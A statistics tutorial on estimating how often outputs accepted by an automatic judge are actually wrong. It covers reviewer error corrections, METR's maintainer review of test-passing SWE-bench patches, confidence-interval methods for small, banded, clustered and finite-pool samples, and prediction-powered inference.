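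A large survey has the same problem. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) examines a Spanish coronavirus survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive. The test detected an estimated 82.1% of infections and gave no false positives in its validation study, but the data were consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.5%. Depending on that rate, the corrected prevalence ranges from 1.9% to 6.1%. The usual interval for the corrected prevalence was misleadingly narrow because it treated the test's error rates as known.

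The correction can produce a negative error rate. If reviewers fail two of 100 outputs and *a* is 3%, the formula gives −1.1%. With the reviewers and the 2% tail from the opening example, the estimate would be negative in about one audit in seven.

The correction depends on the controls being as hard to judge as the audited outputs. The judge gave high scores to the wrong outputs in the tail, so reviewers may miss these errors more often than planted ones. Choi and colleagues show that an auditor can apply the correction to an estimate from score bands if the reviewers' error rates are the same in every band. If reviewers miss more errors in the top band, that band needs its own controls and correction.

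With 100 labels, it is usually better to report the uncorrected rate and show how the corrected rate varies across plausible values of *a* and *m*. If the observed rate is 4.7% and reviewers miss 10% of errors, the true rate is about 4.2% if they wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs as errors, but only 0.9% if they wrongly mark 4%.

### A second reading or a new output

Another way to deal with labeling mistakes is to have several people label the same output, which leaves less time for labeling new outputs. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items is usually more likely to identify the better of two classifiers than a majority vote on fewer items. A numerical search of nearly five billion smaller cases gave the same result. The exceptions include cases where the labeling mistakes favor the worse classifier or where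 new items are expensive to obtain.

The result doesn't carry over directly to estimating an error rate. Random labeling mistakes usually shrink the measured difference between two classifiers without reversing it. But they can bias the estimate of a single error rate, as in the opening example, and adding new outputs doesn't reduce that bias.

The table compares three ways to use about 100 readings in a pool of 1,000, with the same reviewers as before. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which reflects both bias and chance variation.

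| Use of the readings | Outputs labeled | Average estimate, true rate 2% | Typical error | Average estimate, true rate 9.9% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading each | 100 | 4.7% | 3.4 points | 11.6% | 3.5 points |
| Three readings each, majority vote | 33 | 2.2% | 2.5 points | 9.9% | 5.1 points |
| Second reading of failed outputs, third if the two disagree | about 90 | 2.0% | 1.4 points | 9.0% | 3.1 points |

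Reading every output three times helps when the true error rate is 2%, because most outputs marked as failures are false alarms. At 9.9%, the harm from the smaller sample outweighs the benefit of better labels. Rereading only the outputs marked as failures works best in both cases, since there are few of them and they include all the false alarms.

This method can't recover errors that the first reader missed, which is why its average is 9.0% instead of 9.9%. The auditor should add some randomly chosen passed outputs to the outputs sent for a second reading. If the second readers find several errors among them, the first readers are missing too many and the whole sample needs another reading. Adding passed outputs also keeps second readers from assuming that everything they see has already failed.

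These figures assume that readers make mistakes independently. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that several imperfect labels can replace a gold label if their errors are independent after accounting for the true answer and known features of the item. Long or difficult texts can break this condition by leading readers to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all readers are wrong about the same outputs and right about the rest, so a majority vote is no more accurate than a single reader.

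More readings per output are also more useful when the verdict is partly a matter of opinion, such as whether an answer is offensive, than when the auditor is checking arithmetic. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which analyzes ratings of toxic and unsafe text, finds that extra ratings per item can be an efficient way to get statistically significant results when raters differ.

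### METR's review of code that passed its tests

A March 2026 study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, shows how much reviewers' standards can matter. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and automatic tests act as the judge.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 problems. These included all the usable patches that passed the tests: 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 31 appear to be the failing patches that METR used for a separate check.

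METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It did tell them that the patches had passed automatic tests, since the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual checks. They reviewed the patches in waves, with each problem appearing at most once per wave, and METR found no evidence that verdicts became harsher or more lenient in later waves.

As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR had asked them to review as they normally would, with no detailed written standard. It attributes some of the rejections to subjective judgment. The maintainers' average rating for the human patches was about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

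The AI models' average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their average acceptance rate, with test-failing patches counted as rejected. METR then divided the acceptance rates by 68%, the rate for human patches, so that a model matching the human rate would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, so the observed tail error rate was about 61%.

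Dividing by 68% is the same as applying the correction formula with *a* = 32% and *m* = 0. This gives the right share only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the share of passing patches that are good is (39% − 10%) / (68% − 10%), or 50%.

| Assumption about the maintainers | Tail error rate | Gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict is correct | 61% | 35 points |
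| They reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones | 42% | 24 points |
| They reject 32% of good patches and accept 10% of bad ones | 49% | 28 points |

The human patches measure only how often maintainers reject good work, so they can't show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Measuring how often maintainers accept bad work would have required patches with known faults.

The normalization also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from AI. If they recognized some human patches, which were already part of their projects, they may have accepted them more readily, which would make the correction too small. The baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches, and its standard error is about 7 points. Raising or lowering the baseline by that amount changes the normalized gap to about 27 or 20 points, respectively. METR's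 standard error for the gap, 2.7 points, does not include this uncertainty.

The normalized gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether those patches were worse or the reviewer was stricter. Having a second maintainer review part of the sample would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The tests may also have rejected some good patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed. For one of the 27 problems it checked, METR found valid patches that the tests had rejected. Such rejections affect the gap but not the tail error rate, which depends only on patches that passed.

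### Broken code and untidy code

METR recorded the main reason maintainers rejected each patch: failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or poor code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR's report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The 61% therefore isn't the share of passing patches that don't work, but it doesn't reflect only poor code quality either.

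Loosening the standard for a good patch lowers the implied tail error rate from about 61% to 41%, with the same patches and reviewers. Under the looser standard, a passing patch counts as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, which reduces the gap before normalization from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

An auditor should therefore ask separately whether each output works and whether it is good enough to use. Recording only one reason for rejection can make the estimated functional error rate too low, because a reviewer who has already rejected a patch for its style may stop looking for bugs. The auditor should split the human baseline the same way. If maintainers rejected the human patches mostly for style, dividing by 68% would overcorrect the rate of functional failures.

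The 61% figure is already dated. The models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each had one attempt at a patch, without the feedback a human contributor would usually get.

### When reviewers can't decide

Some outputs remain undecided even after a second reading. Leaving them out biases the estimated error rate unless they are wrong as often as the others, which is unlikely if they are harder to judge. The auditor should report the error rate twice, once counting all the undecided outputs as right and once counting them all as wrong.

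Guo's volunteer judged 200 images from the benchmark ImageNet-A and found 14 with a wrong category, 126 with a right one and 60 unclear. The error rate was 10% among the 140 decided images. Among all 200, it would be 7% if all the unclear ones were right and 37% if they were all wrong. In the Erdős study, where 12 of the 212 accepted answers had no definite verdict, the same calculation gives a range of 65% to 70%. These ranges don't include sampling error, and labeling more outputs won't narrow them if the share of undecided outputs stays the same.

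*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends letting reviewers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, because forcing them to choose one loses information when the instructions support more than one answer. The auditor can then distinguish outputs that need more checking from outputs on which the written standard is unclear. If the auditor clarifies the standard, reviewers also have to apply the new version to the outputs they have already labeled.

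Replacing an undecided output with a new random one would bias the sample toward outputs that are easy to judge. The extra time is better spent on the undecided outputs that affect the estimate most. In the running example, with quotas of 47, 29, 14 and 10, one undecided output widens the range by 1.1 percentage points in band A and by 0.5 points in band D.

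## Confidence intervals from few labels

When the labels are in, the auditor has an estimate and needs an interval around it. The interval covers only sampling error, so reviewers' mistakes and undecided outputs come on top of it. The textbook 95% interval for a simple random sample, which earlier sections rounded to two standard errors on each side, is

*e* ± 1.96 × √[*e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*]

where *e* is the share of labeled outputs that are wrong and *n* is the number of labels. For 10 errors in 100 labels, it runs from 4.1% to 15.9%, which is reasonable. For no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if 100 correct outputs proved that the whole pool was correct.

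If 2% of a large pool is wrong, 13% of samples of 100 contain no errors, and the textbook 95% interval misses the true rate in all of them. Its actual coverage at that error rate is about 87%. The formula calculates the standard error from the sample's own error rate, so a sample with too few errors gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

### Three better intervals

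The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. If the true rate were 17.4%, for example, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and an observed rate of 10% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors too low. So 17.4% is the upper end for 10 errors in 100. Solving for both ends, with *z* = 1.96, gives

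{*e* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √[*e* × (1 − *e*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)]} / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which is 5.5% to 17.4% in this case. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, because a fairly high error rate can easily produce a low count. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a shortcut that needs only the textbook formula: add two wrong outputs and two right ones to the sample. With 12 errors in 104, the result is 5.4% to 17.7%.

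The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its upper end is the highest error rate at which a sample would still have at least a 2.5% chance of containing as few errors as the auditor found. Its lower end is the lowest rate at which there would be at least a 2.5% chance of finding as many. Software calculates both from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With *x* errors,

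lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

The lower end is 0% if there are no errors, and the upper end is 100% if every output is wrong. For 10 errors in 100, the interval is 4.9% to 17.6%. *RubricWorld* (2026) points out that the formula involves no prior belief about the error rate, even though it contains a beta distribution. That paper uses one-sided versions of these bounds to decide whether to accept a change to an automatic grader's instructions.

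A Bayesian interval does start from a prior belief. If the auditor considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before labeling, the labels turn that uniform prior into the posterior distribution

Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*)

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 5.6% to 17.5% for 10 errors in 100. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds 0.5 to each count instead of 1 and gives 5.3% to 17.0%.

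| Method | No errors in 100 | 1 error in 100 | 10 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.6% to 17.5% |

The three better methods nearly agree with one another, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula.

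### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample can't show that the error rate is above zero, so only an upper limit is useful. If a share *U* of a large pool is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all right is (1 − *U*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper limit

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of the *n* labeled outputs is an error, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/*n*, or 3.0% for 100 labels. This is lower than the 3.6% in the table because the whole 5% chance of a miss is on one side instead of being split between two.

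The same equation gives the number of clean labels needed to put the error rate below a chosen level with 95% confidence:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean labels needed, large pool | Clean labels needed, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 2% | 149 | 138 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 951 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, counting false alarms on human-written documents as errors. According to the paper, the 95% is the coverage over repeated audits, not the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%.

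An auditor who plans for 59 labels is relying on finding no errors. Even if the true rate is only 1%, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains at least one. With one error in 59, the upper limit rises to 7.8%. To rule out a rate of 5%, the auditor needs 93 labels to allow for one error and 124 to allow for two.

The auditor has to choose among these plans before labeling. If the auditor labels 59 outputs, finds an error and then extends the sample to 93, the pool gets a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of a false assurance above 5%. Plans that allow the auditor to stop early or continue require wider intervals.

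### Exact intervals for a finite pool

The binomial formulas assume that the pool is very large compared with the sample. When the auditor labels 100 of 1,000 outputs, each label also reduces the number of outputs that remain unknown. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probabilities for drawing without replacement. If *T* of the pool's *N* outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains exactly *k* errors is

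C(*T*, *k*) × C(*N* − *T*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) uses this distribution to audit a system that reuses a language model's old answers instead of asking it again. It finds limits on *T* by the Clopper-Pearson method. The upper limit is the largest *T* that gives a sample a sufficient chance of containing no more errors than the auditor found, and the lower limit is the smallest *T* that gives it a sufficient chance of containing at least that many.

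For 10 errors in a sample of 100 outputs from the running example's pool, the 95% interval is 52 to 172 wrong outputs in the whole pool, or 5.2% to 17.2%. The binomial interval was 4.9% to 17.6%, so the correction is small when the sample is a tenth of the pool. It matters more for larger samples, such as those in the last rows of the table above.

Because the number of errors is a whole number, these intervals usually cover the true value more often than their confidence level requires. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) reduce this excess coverage in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*. Their intervals have the smallest possible average size for a given guaranteed coverage, and their free R package, hyperMCI, calculates them.

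### How the methods perform in tests

Coverage is easy to test by simulation, because the researcher sets the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook interval for large samples. At 100 questions, their 95% textbook intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson and beta-posterior intervals had close to the right coverage at every size.

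The true rates in this experiment were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. This was fairly favorable to the textbook interval, because most of the rates were far from the extremes where its formula fails. It also favored the beta posterior, because the even spread matched its uniform prior. Conditions are less favorable for both methods in a tail where few outputs are wrong.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations based on simulations. For yes-or-no data, the simulations covered 12 pass rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes up to 100, with 2,000 samples for each combination.

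| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |

The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the labeled outputs, with replacement, and measures how much the error rate varies among them. It does no better than the textbook formula here, although many researchers use it as a safe general-purpose method. If the original sample contains no errors, neither does any resample, so the interval again has no width. With a true error rate of 2%, 82% of samples of ten outputs contain no errors, and the bootstrap interval misses the true rate for all of them.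 Its coverage improves slowly with more labels, averaging 69% with 15 labels and 91% with 100.

The uniform prior also pulls the estimate towards 50%, which is a weakness when error rates are low. With one error in ten labels, the interval starts at 2.3%, so it excludes a true rate of 2%. An auditor worried about missing errors may accept an overestimate, but the Jeffreys prior distorts the estimate less.

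Wilson is the better default for a two-sided interval, and Arawjo also recommends it. Clopper-Pearson is the right choice when someone will rely on the 95% as a guarantee, because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Its intervals were about 10% wider in these simulations.

### Intervals for banded samples

None of these formulas applies directly to a sample with different quotas in each score band, because a label in one band stands for more outputs than a label in another. The usual method starts from the variance formula for score bands given earlier. In *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling*, Lin, Bun and colleagues (2024) divide by *n*ₕ − 1 instead of *n*ₕ, which corrects for using the sample's error rate in place of the true one. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the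 estimate.

Suppose the auditor uses the Neyman quotas of 37, 31, 23 and 9 labels in the running example and finds 1, 2, 5 and 5 errors.

| Band | Labels | Errors | Contribution to estimate | Contribution to variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 1 | 1.35 points | 1.69 |
| B | 31 | 2 | 1.94 points | 1.62 |
| C | 23 | 5 | 3.26 points | 1.47 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 2.78 points | 0.63 |
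| All | 100 | 13 | 9.3% | 5.42 |

The estimated standard error is 2.3 points, so the normal interval is 9.3% plus or minus 4.6 points, or 4.8% to 13.9%. The interval contains the true rate of 9.9%.

If the sample from a band contains no errors, the band's estimated variance is zero. Band A, which holds half the pool, had one error in its sample. Had that output been correct, the overall estimate would have fallen to 8.0% and the margin from 4.6 to 3.8 points, so the estimate would have looked more precise without any additional labels. About one sample in five would contain no errors from band A, although 20 of its 500 outputs are wrong. Even with all 37 labeled outputs correct, the band could still contain up to 37 errors by the exact one-sided 95% limit, enough to add 3.7 points to the pool's error rate.

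Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, calculated how much this kind of sparseness can reduce a confidence interval's coverage. They study whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewritten versions, and most of the differences they measure are zero, much as most outputs in a tail are right. For a simple random sample from a sparse pool of 1,000 questions, the exact coverage of the 95% normal interval was 91.3% with 50 questions sampled and 94.7% with 200.

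#### A bound that needs no approximation

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for a banded sample that is valid at any sample size. In the form that Choi and colleagues derive, the margin for 95% confidence is

√[(ln 40 / 2) × sum over bands of (*N*ₕ/*N*)² / *n*ₕ]

This formula doesn't use the number of errors the auditor found, so finding none in a band doesn't shrink the margin. For the Neyman sample, the margin is 14.2 points, three times that of the normal interval, and the interval runs from 0% to 23.5%. The margin is this wide partly because the formula covers the case where half of every band is wrong, which the labels in bands A and B make very unlikely. The formula also ignores the finite-population correction. Even with proportional quotas, a margin of 5 points would require 738 labels from a pool of 1,000.

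Opoku and Banahene always report both intervals, and they treat the Hoeffding interval as the main result if there are fewer than 200 labeled questions or fewer than 30 nonzero differences. Under the equivalent rule for error rates, almost every auditor with 100 labels would have to report a margin of about 14 percentage points as the main result. They describe these thresholds as practical guardrails, and an auditor can often get a narrower interval that still allows for clean bands.

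#### Exact limits for each band

Another option is to calculate an exact interval for each band, then add the lower ends together and the upper ends together. With four 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value could be as high as 20%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the auditor allows each band a 1.25% chance of missing, or 0.625% at each end, which is known as a Bonferroni adjustment. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) uses the same adjustment to combine two hypergeometric intervals, one for the treated group and one for the control group.

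| Band | Errors found | Exact limits on wrong outputs in the band |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 37 | 1 to 86 of 500 |
| B | 2 in 31 | 2 to 74 of 300 |
| C | 5 in 23 | 10 to 71 of 150 |
| D | 5 in 9 | 10 to 44 of 50 |
| All | 13 in 100 | 23 to 275 of 1,000 |

The result is 2.3% to 27.5%, even wider than the Hoeffding interval. The true rate would be at the upper end only if all four samples happened to contain unusually few errors. The method is more useful for reporting the bands separately, since all four intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Band D's error rate is then between 20% and 88%. If band D didn't share the allowance with the other bands, its 95% interval would be 24% to 84%.

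Tran-Truong and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling. They draw one random sample from all the documents their system has provisionally rejected and calculate a single limit, rather than a separate limit for each group. The same reasoning suggests that an auditor who needs a guaranteed interval for the whole pool should consider a simple random sample. With 10 errors in 100, its exact interval is 12 percentage points wide, less than half the width of the combined limits above. Banding improves the typical accuracy of the estimate, but the available guarantees for banded samples are much looser.

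#### Simulation from beta posteriors

Webber offers a practical compromise from his study of legal document searches, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. Reviewers label random samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents, and the unretrieved sample often contains few or no relevant documents.

To apply his method to score bands, a computer draws a possible error rate for each band from Beta(*x*ₕ + 0.5, *n*ₕ − *x*ₕ + 0.5), where *x*ₕ is the number of errors among the band's *n*ₕ labels. It then simulates the verdicts on the band's unlabeled outputs at that rate and adds the errors already found. Summing over the bands gives one possible total number of errors in the pool. After 40,000 repetitions, the auditor sorts the totals and takes the middle 95% as the interval. Simulating only the unlabeled outputs builds in the finite-population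 correction.

For the Neyman sample, the interval is roughly 6.3% to 15.8%. It is about as wide as the normal interval but higher, because a band with few errors in its sample could easily have a much higher true error rate but not a much lower one. A band with no errors in its sample still adds uncertainty, because its posterior includes error rates above zero.

| Method | 95% interval for the Neyman sample |
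|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% to 13.9% |
| Simulation from beta posteriors | about 6.3% to 15.8% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 23.5% |
| Exact limits for each band | 2.3% to 27.5% |

Webber tested nine methods on simulated collections. In the scenario modeled on legal searches, the normal interval covered the true value 86% of the time and the simulation method covered it 95% of the time. In small collections, where the samples were a large part of the whole, a version that used the beta distribution without simulating individual documents had 92% coverage, while the full method again had 95%. These tests measured the share of relevant documents found and used two groups of documents instead of four score bands, so they support the method but don't prove that it has 95% coverage in every banded audit.

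The main danger is using too many bands, because the prior adds half an error to each one. Suppose an auditor divides a large pool into ten equal bands and finds no errors in ten labels from each. The posterior mean is 4.5%, whereas a single sample of 100 labels with no errors would give 0.5%. Exact limits are much worse. If the bands share a 5% allowance, each band's upper limit is 41%, and so is the pool's. This is another reason to use only about five bands with 100 labels.

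### Samples with individual weights

When every output has its own inclusion probability, the auditor can estimate the variance with the Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek formula and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. This works well when the sample has many errors and the weights are fairly equal. With few errors it is unreliable for the same reason as the textbook interval, and if the sample has no errors, the estimated variance is again zero.

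If the sample contains no wrong outputs, the auditor can still set an upper limit on the number in the pool, provided each output was selected independently with probability at least *m*. If the pool contains *T* wrong outputs, the chance of selecting none of them is at most (1 − *m*)ᵀ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *T* that makes this bound less than 5%.

| Minimum inclusion probability | Largest number of errors consistent with a clean sample |
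|---|---|
| 0.10 (equal probabilities) | 28 of 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 58 of 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 298 of 1,000 |

All three designs use about 100 labels. The last two minimums come from mixing score-based weights with 50% and 10% equal weights. An auditor who expects a clean sample and wants to show that the error rate is low should therefore keep the probabilities nearly equal, since large differences in weight help only if the sample contains errors.

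### Several outputs from one prompt

If a model misinterprets a prompt, all its answers to that prompt may be wrong. Four labels from one prompt can then contain little more information than one. Whether the interval needs to account for this depends on how the auditor drew the sample and what the estimate is for.

If the auditor draws individual outputs at random from a fixed pool and wants that pool's error rate, the ordinary confidence interval formulas apply even when some outputs share a prompt. The auditor needs to adjust for shared prompts when selecting prompts at random and labeling several outputs from each, or when estimating the error rate on future prompts.

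The clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues describe, accounts for the similarity. For each prompt, the auditor adds up the differences between its verdicts (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and the overall error rate, then squares the total. The clustered variance is

(1/*n*²) × sum over prompts of (sum of *z*ᵢ − *e* over the prompt's labels)²

Suppose the auditor labels four outputs from each of 25 prompts and finds 10 errors. Two prompts have four errors each, two have one each, and the other 21 have none. At the overall error rate of 10%, each prompt would have 0.4 errors on average. Subtracting 0.4 from each prompt's error count and squaring the result gives 12.96 for each prompt with four errors, 0.36 for each with one, and 0.16 for each with none. These squares add up to 30, so the variance of the estimated error rate is 30/100² = 0.0030. The ordinary formula, which treats all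 100 labels as independent, gives 0.0009.

The ratio of the two variances, 3.3 here, is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective number of labels, here 30. Using 30 instead of 100 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 5.5%–17.4% to 3.5%–25.6%.

For planning, a simpler version is useful. If the auditor labels *m* outputs from each prompt and the verdicts on two outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of *ρ*,

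design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With four outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels give the same precision as 40 independent ones. The design effect is 1 if each prompt has only one output, whatever the correlation. When labels are the main expense, the auditor should therefore spread them over as many prompts as possible.

With few labels, clustered intervals based on the normal approximation still contained the true rate too rarely in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. The only method with the right coverage at all sample sizes was a Bayesian model in which each prompt has its own error rate. The researchers generated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage. It is still a reasonable choice for an auditor who can't avoid clustered labels, and they provide short Python code for it.

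If a clustered sample contains no errors, its labels don't vary, so a design effect can't be estimated from them. The cautious approach is to use the number of prompts, not outputs, as the sample size. If all 100 outputs from 25 random prompts are right, the zero-error formula with *n* = 25 gives an upper limit of 11.3%, compared with 3.0% for 100 independent labels.

### One-sided limits and what to report

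In many audits, the auditor only needs to know whether the error rate is below an acceptable level. The auditor can then compute just an upper limit, allowing a 5% chance that the true rate is above it instead of the 2.5% allowed by a two-sided 95% interval. For 10 errors in 100, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 16.4%, compared with a two-sided upper limit of 17.6%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of limit for the failure rate among the cases that a language-model judge is allowed to decide.

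The Wilson formula is less suitable for one-sided limits. Webber notes that its intervals miss the true rate too often on one side and too rarely on the other. These imbalances can offset each other in the overall coverage of a two-sided interval, but not in a one-sided limit. With no errors in 100 labels, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is 2.6%. If the true rate were 2.7%, 6.5% of samples would contain no errors, so the limit would be too low more often than the nominal 5%. Clopper-Pearson avoids this problem, as does the hypergeometric version for a finite pool.

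Before buying labels, the auditor should check whether the planned sample could give a useful answer. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a large pool is below 10%, a random sample of 100 can contain at most four errors. A pool with a true rate of 5% would pass this test only 44% of the time. A failed test would mean the evidence was insufficient, so the auditor should report the interval to keep readers from taking the failure as proof of a high error rate.

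As with the score cutoff, the analyst has to choose the confidence level and either a one-sided or a two-sided interval before the labels arrive.

A report should give the counts as well as the percentages: "Of 100 outputs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, 10 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with an exact 95% interval of 5.2% to 17.2%." For a banded sample, it should list the size, labels and errors of every band, so that readers can recalculate the estimate and see which bands had no errors. It should also name the interval method, because different methods gave upper ends from 13.9% to 27.5% for the same 13 errors. With about 100 banded labels, the simulated interval is the best main result. The Hoeffding interval should appear beside it when falsely assuring readers that the error rate is low would do serious harm.

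## Using judge scores and older labels to sharpen the estimate

After buying 100 gold labels in the running example, the auditor still has 900 outputs with a judge score but no gold label, and perhaps some labels from an earlier audit. Using this information costs almost nothing, but in the tail, judge scores usually improve the estimate only a little, and old labels can add a large bias.

### Correcting the judge's average

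In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, the judge predicts the verdict on every output, and the auditor uses gold labels to correct the average prediction. One minus the judge's score can serve as the predicted chance of error. If every output in the running example scores at the middle of its band, the predictions average 5.0% over the pool. Suppose a simple random sample of 100 outputs contains 10 errors, and the predictions for those outputs average 5.2%. The predictions for the labeled outputs were too low by 4.8 percentage points on average, so the auditor adds that difference to the pool average and gets 9.8%.

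Let *g*ᵢ be the predicted chance that output *i* is wrong, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

estimate = average of *g*ᵢ over the pool + average of (*z*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) over the labeled outputs

variance = (1 − *n*/*N*) × variance of (*z*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) / *n*

The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because a random sample measures their average mistake without bias. Without the correction, the result would depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge setups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures for the same responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

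Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise. In the running example, PPI gives a standard error of 2.91 points, compared with 2.83 for the plain share of errors in the sample, because outputs with higher judge scores are wrong more often.

Later versions of PPI solve this with a weight, *λ*, that controls how much the predictions count. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write it as a mixture of PPI and the ordinary estimate, which is the same as

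estimate = *e* + *λ* × (average *g*ᵢ over the pool − average *g*ᵢ over the labeled outputs)

where *e* is the error rate in the sample. The bracket measures the luck of the draw. If the sampled outputs look more error-prone than the pool, the bracket is negative, and a positive weight moves the estimate down. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. For a simple random sample from the pool, the best weight is

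*λ* = covariance of *z*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ / variance of *g*ᵢ

With this weight, the variance is (1 − *r*²) times that of the ordinary estimate, where *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the verdicts.

The best weight in the running example is negative, at −3.1, because the outputs the judge scores highest are wrong most often. Using it would reduce the standard error to 2.72 points, but an auditor who has found only ten errors can't estimate it reliably. Some versions of PPI also restrict the weight to between 0 and 1. The best allowed weight here would then be 0, which means ignoring the scores.

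### Why the gain shrinks in the tail

The correlation has to be fairly high before the predictions save many labels:

| Correlation *r* | Reduction in variance | Reduction in standard error | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 101 labels |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 110 labels |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 133 labels |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 196 labels |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 526 labels |

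High correlations are rare among the highest-scored outputs because the cutoff removes most of the variation in scores. Suppose a judge's scores are perfectly accurate probabilities, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Over all outputs, the correlation between predictions and verdicts is 0.58, and using the scores makes an estimate from 100 labels as precise as one from 150 labels alone. Among outputs that score 0.90 or more, the predicted chance of error ranges only from 0% to 10%. The correlation there is 0.13, and 100 labels are equivalent to only 102, even though the scores are still perfectly accurate.

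A judge that only accepts or rejects can't sharpen the estimate, because every output in its tail has the same verdict and the bracket in the formula is always zero.

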